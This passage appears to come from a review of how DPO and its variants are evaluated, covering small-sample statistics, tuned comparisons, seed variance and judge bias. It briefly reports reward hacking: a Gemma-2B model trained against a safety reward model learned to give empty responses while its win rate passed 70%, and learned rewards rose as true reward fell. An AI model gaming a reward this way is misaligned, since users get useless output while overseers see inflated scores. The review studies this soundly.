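Wu and colleagues compared seven threshold options for β-DPO and found win rates that differed by 3.9 points from lowest to highest. On 256 prompts, the gap between the lowest and highest of seven equally good options would average 8.4 points if their errors were independent, or 5.5 with the correlation assumed above. The actual spread could therefore be chance, unless the test used many more prompts. However, the adaptive threshold that scored highest was part of the method's design, so it wasn't just an arbitrary option that happened to score highest.

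Choosing a checkpoint raises the same problem. Zhang and Ranganath recommend using a measure other than loss, such as the win rate itself, because the DPO loss can keep improving while the win rate falls. They show that this can happen even when the loss is calculated on fresh responses from the model instead of stored ones. But if ten checkpoints are equally good and a researcher publishes the highest of their win rates, luck accounts for about three to five points of that figure.

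Choosing a checkpoint on one set of prompts and testing it once on another gives a win rate with no selection bias, even if the researcher picked the wrong checkpoint. On HH-RLHF, the extra test mainly requires more judge verdicts, because the dataset has plenty of test prompts.

Testing many variants also increases the risk of a false discovery. If five variants are no better than DPO and each has an independent 5% chance of a significant result, the chance that at least one looks significant is 23%. Holm's method reduces this risk by requiring the smallest of *m* p-values to be below 0.05/*m*, the next below 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on until one fails. *evalci* applies such a correction across all pairs of models in the data, so users can't weaken it by counting only the comparisons they plan to report.

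Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, measured how often choosing the highest-scoring prompt would be a mistake. A small model sorted 120 support tickets into categories using eight prompts, and Arawjo repeatedly drew 20 tickets at random. In 43% of draws, the prompt with the highest score on those 20 tickets was not the best overall. Some of these mistakes would matter little, since the second-best prompt may be almost as good.

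### What evalstats recommends for small tests

Arawjo's paper introduces evalstats, a software package that chooses statistical methods for evaluations with few items. Its recommendations cover 15 to 100 items, and it reports no statistics below 15. For results that are either right or wrong, or won or lost, it recommends the following:

| Purpose | Method | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Interval for one rate | Wilson | Moves the centre of the interval towards 50%, most strongly in small samples |
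| Interval for a paired difference | Bonett-Price | Adds one to each count of prompts on which the verdicts differ |
| p-value for a paired difference | McNemar mid-p | Counts only half the probability of the exact result observed |
| Several intervals at once | Šidák | Widens each interval so that all of them together are right 95% of the time |

For 12 wins out of 20, the ordinary formula gives an interval of 38.5% to 81.5%, while Wilson's gives 38.7% to 78.1%. In the McNemar example, the Bonett-Price interval for A's lead runs from −0.6 to 10.6 points, and the mid-p value is 0.08. With ten comparisons, the Šidák correction uses a 99.5% interval for each.

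Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. A bootstrap draws many new samples from the observed results, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the estimate varies. If the methods differ on only one or two prompts in a small test, many of the new samples contain none of those prompts, so the interval comes out too narrow.

Arawjo tested the methods by simulating data with known true values and counting how often each method's 95% intervals contained the true value. The simulated win-or-loss data had success rates from 2% to 98% and included deliberately lopsided comparisons. A second test used small samples of real benchmark results, with the full benchmark score as the true value. The table shows how often the intervals for paired differences contained the true value.

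| Interval and data | 15 items | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap, simulated | 62.9% | 82.8% | 88.6% |
| Bootstrap, real | 83.0% | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| Bonett-Price, simulated | 99.2% | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| Bonett-Price, real | 98.2% | 96.9% | 96.8% |

The evidence against the bootstrap is strong for very small tests but weaker near 100 items, where it did well on real data. Much of its poor record comes from the extreme simulated cases. Bonett-Price has the opposite problem, with intervals that are wider than necessary. In a comparison of eight prompts, evalstats ruled out the worst one in only 3% of draws with 20 tickets, but in 97% with 80 tickets.

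Arawjo leaves to future work both methods designed for win rates and a full test of intervals for repeated runs. The recommendations should still apply to a win rate without ties, because each result is either a win or a loss. But for 154 wins out of 256, the Wilson interval and the ordinary one differ by less than 0.3 points at either end. At the usual size of an HH-RLHF test, reporting any reasonable interval matters more than choosing the best one.

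None of these intervals corrects for a biased judge. Arawjo shows the danger with 860 student essays on four topics. Six language models scored the essays, and their average scores agreed fairly well with those of human raters (κ = 0.66 on a sample). A standard test on the models' scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores for all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47).

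The package addresses this with prediction-powered inference, which combines judge scores for every item with human labels for a random sample. In its simplest form, the method measures the gap between the judge's average and the human average on the labelled items, then shifts the overall score by that amount. The interval accounts for the uncertainty in this shift. With this correction, the difference on the essays was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

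Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each method and gives a formula for what the judge adds to them. If *m* of *N* items have human labels and ρ is the correlation between judge and human scores, the result is about as precise as one from

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac{m}{N}\right)}$$

human labels alone. With 30 labels, 300 judged items and a ρ² of 0.4, that is 47 labels, a gain of 17. Arawjo considers a judge worth using at about that level and not worth the trouble below 0.2. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the two best judges in Han and Kim's study, agreed with voters about 70% of the time when it picked a winner. That corresponds to a ρ² of roughly 0.16, so its 300 verdicts would be worth only about five extra human labels.

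## Do reported gains survive controlled comparison?

Most reported gains don't survive controlled comparison. When one team trains every method from the same starting model, on the same data and with careful tuning, most variants of DPO perform about as well as DPO. A missing gain may mean that the method offers no improvement, that the improvement is too small for the experiment to detect, or that it appears only with certain models or data.

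### Early comparisons

The first controlled studies examined DPO and PPO, which the DPO paper could compare on dialogue only through a stand-in. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) separated the effects of the data, the training procedure and the loss. According to *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), each study covered only two or three algorithms. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) covered 17 algorithms in 3,500 training runs, but at a single model size, so it couldn't show whether the ranking changes as models grow.

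### Eight methods, each tuned

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared DPO with seven later methods. In one experiment, they trained Llama 3.2 3B to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. They applied every method to the same SFT model, using the same preference pairs. For each method, they tried at least six values of β and up to four learning rates, then kept the best result. GPT-4o compared the summaries with reference summaries for 500 posts. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on Arena-Hard.

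In the table, ties on TL;DR count as half a win.

| Method | Type of loss | TL;DR win rate, 3B model | Arena-Hard win rate, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 38.0% | 2.6% |
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.7% | 19.0% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.6% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.7% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.5% | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.9% | 17.3% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 92.3% | 15.1% |
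| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.6% | 15.2% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.7% | 13.5% |

On TL;DR, every method raised the win rate by about 50 points or more, and the choice of method hardly mattered. Seven of the eight methods are within 2.4 points of each other, and the unpaired margin of error for a difference between two of them is about 3.4 points. Only ASFT trails DPO by more than the margin of error (4.0 points, with a margin of 3.8 for that comparison), and that difference wouldn't be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

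The seven methods may still differ in quality. The test is saturated at win rates near 92%, where detecting a given difference in strength takes over three times as many prompts as it would near 50%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between ORPO's 90.5% and APO-Zero's 92.9% implies that APO-Zero would beat ORPO in 58% of direct comparisons, an advantage too small for this test to detect.

The pattern is clearer on Arena-Hard, where all four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones, and the same happened with Mistral 7B. The loss in a pairwise method, such as DPO, depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. A pointwise method has separate terms for raising the chosen response's score and lowering the rejected one's, however far apart the scores already are. A permutation test comparing the two groups gives p = 0.014, the smallest value possible, because there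 are only 70 ways to split eight methods into two groups of four.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity on pairs it already ranks correctly. That would matter less on an easy task such as TL;DR, where the model has capacity to spare.

They also tested the methods on mathematics problems, which can be scored without a judge. With Qwen 2.5 14B, the pairwise methods averaged between 31.5% and 32.8% across six benchmarks, and the pointwise methods between 30.8% and 31.0%. With the 7B model, the two groups' averages overlapped. DPO had the highest average at both sizes, though ORPO nearly matched it at 14B.

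The paper concludes that, after tuning, every method performs about as well as DPO or worse. Yet SimPO and ORPO scored 2.5 and 1.9 points above DPO on Arena-Hard. Each score is uncertain by about two points either way, so these leads could be due to chance, or they could be real gains that the benchmark is too small to confirm.

The tuning was extensive, using about 651 GPU-days across all the experiments, but it may not have found every method's best settings. On Llama 3.1 8B, DPO and IPO did best at the highest learning rate tried, and three of the four pointwise methods did best at the lowest, so a wider range might have improved either group's results. SimPO was run at only one learning rate in that experiment, so it might also have done better at another.

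### What tuning can do on its own

ASFT and ORPO originally had no β parameter. When Gorbatovski and colleagues added one and tuned it, ASFT's win rate on TL;DR rose by 43.4 points. Without that change, ASFT would have won only about 44% of comparisons and appeared ineffective.

| What changed | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| β added to ASFT and tuned | TL;DR win rate | +43.4 points |
| β added to ORPO and tuned | TL;DR win rate | +7.0 points |
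| β added to ASFT and tuned | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | +8.3 points |
| β added to ORPO and tuned | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | +3.5 points |
| ORPO's preference loss applied after SFT instead of both at once | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | +9.3 points |
| Best instead of worst of the eight tuned methods | TL;DR win rate | +5.2 points |

An untuned baseline can produce a larger apparent gain than any difference between the tuned methods. For DPO on TL;DR, Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.5, but Gorbatovski and colleagues found that 0.05 worked best. On UltraFeedback with the 8B model, the best value was 0.003. A paper that tunes its own method but runs DPO at a published β is probably using a weaker baseline than tuned DPO.

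The starting model matters too. ORPO was designed to train a base model in one stage by adding an SFT loss to a preference loss. Trained that way, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 14.8%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. When Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned the model first and then applied only ORPO's preference loss, the win rate rose to 24.1%. Most of the apparent gap between the methods came from whether SFT was a separate first stage.

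The ranking also shifts with the amount of supervised fine-tuning data. Most methods reached at least 95% of their full-dataset score with a tenth of the data. With 3% of the data, ASFT beat ORPO and SimPO, although it scored lower than both with the full dataset.

A component can also help in one method and not in another. SimPO adds a margin to its loss, so that the chosen response must beat the rejected one by a set amount. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) added the same margin to DPO after tuning β. Results on AlpacaEval 2 got steadily worse as the margin grew. They identified seven kinds of change across more than ten DPO variants and judged four of the seven useful. When they tuned DPO and IPO separately, DPO did better.

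### Nineteen variants, five seeds each

Li tested many more loss functions, but measured accuracy in mathematics instead of win rates. Li trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B with DPO and 19 variants, using five random seeds for each. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to training problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, and Li tested the trained models on 1,319 other GSM8K problems.

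| Method | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds | Difference from DPO | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | – | – |
| BetaDPO | 45.8% | 4.3 | −4.0 | 0.11 |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

Li made 19 comparisons and therefore required a p-value below 0.0026 for significance. No variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li compares this result with a 2018 study of generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator, in which most variants did no better than the original.

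Li concludes that changing the loss adds only about one point and that practitioners can safely use standard DPO, but the experiment is too small to show this. Li puts the power to detect a one-point difference at 80%, yet DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds. If a variant's results vary as much, five runs per method give 80% power only for a true difference of about 4.6 points, or almost eight at Li's stricter significance threshold. ORPO's four-point lead may well be real, since the experiment could miss a true difference of that size.

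BetaDPO appears to be Li's implementation of β-DPO. Its result provides no evidence that the gain Wu and colleagues reported carries over to mathematics. However, the result isn't a failed replication, because the model, data and measure were all different.

A programming error also weakens the study. Li found afterwards that the software for ordering the training data ignored the random seed, so runs that should have differed were identical. Li fixed this and retrained five methods with three seeds each at 1.5B. SimPO's accuracy fell from 43.4% to 38.7% and DPO's from 51.2% to 49.1%, but the ranking of the methods didn't change. In the experiment with 20 methods, 12 still had identical final losses for all five seeds, which is hard to reconcile with the accuracy table, where every method's accuracy varies between seeds.

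The corrected runs are weak evidence that a variant can beat DPO. IPO's win rate averaged 52.2%, compared with 49.1% for DPO, and all three IPO runs scored higher than all three DPO runs. However, Li didn't tune DPO's β for this task.

### Does the ranking change with model size?

Li also trained five of the methods on larger and smaller versions of Qwen 2.5. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K. Strict matching accepts only answers in the required format, while flexible matching also accepts answers written in other ways.

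| Method | 0.5B, strict | 1.5B, strict | 3B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

Under strict matching, SimPO goes from last place at the smaller sizes to first at 7B, which Li calls a complete ranking inversion. But its 2.0-point lead over DPO is smaller than the unpaired margin of 2.7 points. Under flexible matching, DPO leads SimPO by 4.0 points, and SimPO is second to last. Li attributes SimPO's rise largely to better formatting. Li also trained the 7B models before the seeding fix and didn't retrain them.

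The change in SFT's position is more convincing. SFT beat all four preference methods at 1.5B and lost to all of them at 7B, whichever way Li matched the answers. SimPO's lead over SFT under flexible matching was tiny, but DPO beat SFT by almost five points. Li trained the 7B models by updating only a small set of added parameters, whereas the main runs at smaller sizes updated the whole model. Li found little difference between the two ways of training at 3B, so model size is the more likely explanation.

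Differences between methods depend on the task as well as on model size. The 1.5B models differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K, counting one trained with reinforcement learning, but by only 0.54 points on MATH, which has harder problems. An advantage on the task used for training may be a poor guide to performance on other tasks.

### Equal settings can be unfair

Li used one learning rate throughout and didn't tune the variants separately. This matches how many practitioners work, since few can afford to search for the best settings. But it can penalize a method whose best settings are unusual, and SimPO is probably an example. Its loss for one pair is

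$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,g - \gamma\big), \qquad g = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_l)}{|y_l|}$$

where *g* is the gap in average log-probability per token and γ is the margin. The model reaches the margin when *g* equals γ/β. Li lists β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, which puts the required gap at 5. The tokens of the chosen response would have to be, on average, about 148 times as probable as those of the rejected one.

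SimPO's developers recommended a γ/β of 0.5 for the Llama 8B setting, a tenth of Li's value. Gorbatovski and colleagues also used Qwen 2.5 in their mathematics tests, with 7B and 14B models. The best β for SimPO was 20 for both models, with a γ/β of 0.8 for the 7B model and 0.05 for the 14B model.

These settings determine the weight that the loss gives a pair, which is σ(γ − β*g*). With Li's values, the weight falls only from 0.62 to 0.60 as *g* rises from 0 to 1, so training keeps pushing the two responses apart almost as hard as at the start. With the best values for the 7B model, it falls from nearly 1 to 0.02 over the same range.

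After tuning, SimPO scored 78.9% on GSM8K with the 7B model, and DPO scored 83.0%. With the 14B model, SimPO scored 85.9% and DPO 87.3%. DPO's leads of 4.1 and 1.4 points were much smaller than its 11.5-point lead in Li's experiment with a 1.5B model. The models and training data differ, so the settings may not explain the whole change.

The best settings for a method also vary between models. DPO did best at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ on Llama 3.1 8B and at 3 × 10⁻⁷ on Mistral 7B. A study that used either value for both models would understate how well DPO can perform on one of them.

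A method that does well at its default settings may deserve attention even if a tuned DPO can match it, because users can skip the hyperparameter search. But a higher win rate than an untuned DPO doesn't support the claim that the new loss is better in itself, because the comparison doesn't show what each method can achieve after tuning.

### How much do repeated runs differ?

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on how much win rates vary between seeds. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, they tested ways of choosing training pairs in online DPO, where the model writes new responses during training, a judge labels pairs of them, and DPO updates the model. They trained four models of up to seven billion parameters on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback prompts, with three seeds per setting, and measured win rates against the SFT model.

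The table compares their results for randomly chosen pairs with Li's accuracy figures.

| Training | Measure | Seeds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, DPO at 1.5B after the seeding fix | GSM8K accuracy | 3 | 0.6 points |
| Li, DPO at 1.5B in the 20-method study | GSM8K accuracy | 5 | 2.3 points |
| Li, DPO at 3B | GSM8K accuracy | 2 | 2.0 points |
| Oh and colleagues, median of 27 settings | Win rate | 3 | 2.9 points |
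| Oh and colleagues, most variable setting | Win rate | 3 | 38.7 points |

If the standard deviation is 2.9 points, two training runs of the same method would have to differ by about eight points for the difference to be significant. Ordinary DPO on stored pairs may vary less than online DPO, where small early differences change the later training data.

In 7 of the 27 settings, the standard deviation was above seven points. The most variable setting had a mean win rate of 73.7%, which would fit two runs near 96% and a third near 29%. An average over three seeds describes such results poorly, because no run is near it.

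### When a higher win rate hides a worse model

Oh and colleagues compared random pairs with active preference learning, which picks the prompts on which the model is most uncertain and then the pairs whose DPO scores differ most. Both methods used the same prompts, number of training steps and labelling budget. Active selection gave no consistent improvement in win rate and took about 20 times as long per training cycle. With GPT-5-mini as the judge on harmlessness prompts, random pairs gave higher win rates for all three models, by 3 to 19 points. Active selection did sometimes prevent a model from collapsing with the weaker judges.

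Win rates did not reliably move with models' average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, measured before and after training. Across the 24 combinations of judge, model and selection method for harmlessness, the rank correlation between win rate and accuracy was −0.33, so higher win rates tended to go with slightly lower accuracy. The correlation pools results from several judges and isn't statistically significant, but it does not support the idea that a higher win rate means a more capable model.

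The win rate can be badly misleading. In one run, Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with a safety reward model as the judge. Responses averaged 206 characters at the start. After 300 steps, 15 of 16 sampled responses were empty, and from step 500 all of them were, yet the win rate had passed 70%. Empty responses are harmless, and the reward model evidently scored them higher than the reference responses.

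The same kind of training could improve both win rates and benchmark accuracy, depending on the dataset. On the helpfulness prompts, training with DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model, produced win rates above 80% and raised benchmark accuracy in all six combinations. On the harmlessness prompts, win rates were often higher, but accuracy fell in all six, by as much as 12 points on average.

The usual HH-RLHF test is less exposed to this risk because its training labels come from people. No such collapses occurred on the harmlessness prompts with GPT-5-mini, a stronger judge. The risk is greatest when a weak judge both supplies the training labels and evaluates the result.

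Training on newly sampled outputs can still bring gains that no change to the loss function has matched. In Li's experiment with a 1.5B-parameter model, a reinforcement-learning method that samples new answers during training reached 58.0% on GSM8K, 8.9 points above DPO and 3.6 above SFT. At 0.5B it scored slightly below DPO, and on MATH the two were level. The gain therefore depends on model size and task, and training took about six times as long as SFT.

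### Variants that may beat a tuned DPO

Some papers still report clear improvements. In *SimPER*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) propose a method without β, a margin or a reference policy. It raises the average probability per token of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. They report gains of up to 5.7 points over existing methods on AlpacaEval 2 and the best average ranking across ten other benchmarks. Their argument doesn't depend on equal tuning, since the method is designed to avoid a hyperparameter search. But the 5.7-point gain comes from the most favourable comparison, which may not be the one with DPO.

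SimPER's results also conflict with the pattern on Arena-Hard, where pointwise methods did worse than pairwise ones. SimPER is pointwise because its loss has separate terms for the chosen and rejected responses. Pairwise losses may not have an advantage over every pointwise method, or SimPER's gains may depend on the models and baselines used. Only a direct comparison with tuned pairwise methods would settle this.

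Combining several changes may work better than any one of them. RainbowPO normalizes scores by length, adjusts the loss for each prompt and mixes the usual reference policy with SimPO's margin. Zhao and colleagues report that it raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.92% to 51.66%, and that removing any of these parts lowered the win rate. The 29-point gain is measured from the model before preference training, so it includes whatever ordinary DPO would have added.

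Better training pairs may help more than a better loss. In *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found DPO more stable and effective than its variants at writing in the style of individual users. They kept the DPO loss but chose training pairs using scores from an outside evaluator, and they report that this improved both style and quality. Active preference learning, by contrast, chose pairs using only the model's own probabilities. The outside scores gave training new information about which responses were good, which a new loss on the same pairs can't provide.

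## What would a better test look like?

A better test would compare the new method directly with well-tuned DPO, over several training runs and on fresh prompts. It would also have people check some of the verdicts. Each of the main alternatives to the usual win rate meets some of these requirements.

| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known true reward | Which method best optimizes a given set of preferences | Whether people share those preferences | Training runs |
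| Human votes on trained models | Which model people prefer | Whether the result holds for other starting models | Thousands of votes |
| Head-to-head judging | Which method's responses a judge prefers | Whether the judge is biased | Tuning and retraining both methods |
| Checkable answers | Whether responses are correct | Whether people like them | Little beyond generating the answers |

### Film reviews with a known reward

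In the film-review experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. The model saw the first two to eight tokens of an IMDb review and had to continue it in a positive tone. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2-large on reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and formed all six possible pairs from each set. The chosen continuation in each pair was the one the classifier scored as more positive, so the 150,000 labels contain no errors by definition.

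They then carried out 22 training runs with DPO, PPO and some simpler methods, varying how tightly each run held the model to the reference policy. DPO had four values of β, from 0.05 to 5. Every 100 steps they measured the average reward and the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference policy:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The KL divergence of the trained model from the original is the average, over responses the trained model writes, of the logarithm of how many times more probable training made each one. It is zero if training changed nothing. Picking the best of *n* samples gives a divergence of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 3.9 for the best of 128.

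DPO had the highest reward at every level of divergence. It beat even a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's own scores, so PPO's lower reward can't be due only to a poor reward model. Either DPO optimizes better or PPO was badly tuned, although Rafailov and colleagues tried both an off-the-shelf implementation and one they had improved. The task is also short and easy. The DPO runs differed in β, so the experiment doesn't measure how much results vary between seeds.

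### Why divergence matters

A single win rate per method can mislead because win rates rise and then fall as a model moves away from its starting point. In their 2024 study of overoptimization, Rafailov and colleagues found this pattern on TL;DR for DPO and SLiC, and more weakly for IPO. Models that were freer to move did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. With *d* as the square root of the divergence, a curve of this form fitted the win rates well:

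$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Suppose that *R* is the gain in percentage points over the starting model, *a* is 20 and *b* is 10. The gain is 20 points at a divergence of 1, peaks at 27 points at a divergence of 7.4, and falls back to 20 at a divergence of 25. Two papers could therefore report gains seven points apart for the same method only because one model was trained further. Plotting gain against divergence for several settings of each method shows whether a new method has a better curve or was only stopped at a better point.

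Divergence isn't a fair scale for every comparison, however. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model as the true reward and found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-*n* sampling for the same improvement, but reached a higher peak. Comparing the two at equal divergence would favour best-of-*n* and miss that higher peak. A model can also diverge in ways that don't affect quality. A paper should therefore show the whole curve and also compare each method at its best setting, chosen on separate prompts.

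### The Ground-Truth Judge

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, applied the known-reward design to chat. Their "Ground-Truth Judge" was Nemotron-4-340B-RM, a large reward model from NVIDIA. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, sampled several responses to each of 120,000 prompts, and scored them with the reward model. For each prompt, they used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and a random other response as the rejected one.

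Sun and colleagues then used the same reward model to judge whether each trained model's responses beat those of the SFT model. They used 1,024 prompts to choose settings and checkpoints, and another 1,024 for the test. They trained the 8B models three times at the best setting, with the data in a different order each time.

| Method | What it could use in training | Win rate, 8B | Win rate, 70B |
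|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Labelled pairs | 70.5% ± 1.2 | 81.7% |
| SimPO | Labelled pairs | 71.6% ± 1.1 | 79.6% |
| KTO | Labelled responses | 65.8% ± 3.0 | 68.9% |
| Online RPO | True reward for new responses | 78.6% ± 0.1 | 85.7% |
| Online RPO, learned reward | Reward model trained on the labelled pairs | 57.3% ± 1.6 | 52.9% |

DPO and SimPO performed about equally well, which agrees with the other controlled comparisons. Online RPO, which trains on newly sampled responses, beat both when it could query the true reward, but did much worse than both when it had to learn the reward from the labelled pairs. In that case the learned reward kept rising while the true reward fell. A researcher with only human labels, as in HH-RLHF, can't query the true reward, so a test with a known reward should hide it from every method during training.

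Sun and colleagues also report that the true reward rose clearly during training, while scores on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark judged by a language model, fluctuated too much to show a trend. The true reward showed a clearer trend partly because the training pairs encode the same reward that the test measures.

### Do synthetic results apply to people?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that their results might not transfer to real preferences, for instance because reward models are correlated with one another. If a learned reward model makes the same mistakes as the "true" one, optimizing it will look safer than it would if people judged the outputs. The set-up also leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what they want.

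Clean labels make the problem easier too. In both the film-review and Ground-Truth Judge experiments, the higher-scoring response was always chosen, whereas Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of pairs. A test with clean labels can't measure the benefit of a method designed to tolerate bad ones. Researchers could bring the test closer to HH-RLHF by drawing each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability.

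Researchers can also train the true reward on human choices. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses votes on stories posted to Reddit, but describes the result as a model of the ordering the votes imply, not of the judgments people would give if asked.

### Human votes on trained models

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, went further by having people judge the trained models, to find out which measurements of a reward model predict how good a language model it will produce. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts and had nine reward models label the responses. They then trained nine copies of Llama with DPO, one on each set of labels, so the copies differed only in which reward model had labelled their data.

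For six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users compared responses from these nine models and three untrained ones without knowing which model wrote which. They cast 12,190 votes, about 2,000 involving each model. The table lists the resulting scores with two measurements of the reward models on hard prompts: how often each reward model picks the response a person voted for, and how closely its ranking of 20 chat systems matches the human ranking.

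| Reward model | Agreement with single votes | Rank correlation over 20 systems | Human score of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| *No further training* | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
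| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

Each score is uncertain by about 10 points. The best model scored 38 points above the untrained one, which corresponds to a win rate of about 55%. Four of the nine trained models did no better than the model they started from.

Agreement with single votes best predicted the human result, while rank correlation over systems predicted almost nothing. Skywork-Gemma-27B ranked the 20 systems most accurately but produced one of the weakest models. In their web summary of *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues suggest that agreement with single votes may matter more for training and rank correlation more for evaluating systems, so the model that is best for labelling training data may not be best for comparing systems.

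Across all the measurements, the predictions reached a correlation of 0.77 with the human scores. Frick and colleagues found this correlation after trying many combinations of measure and topic, and with nine models, its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Scores on RewardBench, a popular benchmark for reward models, correlated negatively with the human result. But Frick and colleagues had picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, which left little variation for it to explain.

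Newer reward models match people's preferences more often. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 70.6% agreement with the same kind of votes for its 8B model, against 61.0% for InternLM2-20B. It would take new votes to establish whether newer reward models also produce better language models.

The Ground-Truth Judge experiment used the same Nemotron reward model as the last row of the table. In that experiment, DPO beat the SFT model in 70% to 82% of comparisons, as judged by the reward model. When Frick and colleagues trained on the reward model's labels, human voters saw no improvement. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through preference training and so had less to gain than the SFT model. Even so, a large gain under a synthetic judge is not enough to show that people would prefer the trained model.

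Human votes give the most direct evidence, but they are expensive, which is why Frick and colleagues tested only nine reward models. A researcher comparing two methods needs far fewer votes than they collected. About 780 votes are enough to detect a 55% win rate in a direct comparison with 80% power, provided that the one model trained with each method is representative of that method.

### Head-to-head against a tuned DPO

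Comparing the two methods' responses directly avoids the ranking errors that a third response can introduce, and it takes fewer judgments. Sun and colleagues could have compared SimPO with DPO this way with almost no extra computation, because their judge was a reward model.

Tuning alone can change win rates substantially, so both methods need the same number of training runs and the same prompts for choosing among those runs. Both also need to be compared with the SFT model, because a method can beat DPO even when both make the model worse.

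One drawback of a head-to-head win rate is that it measures only the methods being compared. Authors can reduce this problem by publishing their models' responses, so that later researchers can compare a new method's responses with them without repeating the training.

### Tasks with checkable answers

For mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, a program can check the answer, so no judge's taste affects the score. But the response people prefer may not be the correct one. Frick and colleagues included a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably favours the longer response. On hard prompts it agreed with 59.8% of human votes, a higher rate than three of the nine reward models achieved. On pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, it picked the correct one 46% of the time, and 31% of the time for programming problems.

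Reward models' accuracy on these pairs helped to predict the human scores, but less well than their agreement with human votes did. Mathematics was the most useful subject. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the human scores for style, the predictions based on accuracy didn't weaken, whereas those based on agreement with human votes weakened slightly.

Checkable pairs can also be used to test a judge. Claude 3.5 picked the correct answer 68% of the time with Arena-Hard's instructions and 59% of the time with AlpacaEval's. A researcher could use such a test to choose the judge's instructions before seeing any results for the new method.

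Most HH-RLHF prompts have no checkable answer, and a small model may fail nearly every hard mathematics problem however it is trained. In a paper on preference optimization, tasks with checkable answers are most useful for testing whether training has damaged other abilities.

### A protocol for comparing one method with DPO

Suppose a team wants to know whether its new method beats DPO on HH-RLHF prompts when both start from the same SFT model and train on the same pairs. The numbers below are one reasonable choice.

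1. Set aside 300 prompts for choosing settings and 2,500 others for the final test. Use separate judging questions for helpfulness and harmlessness prompts.
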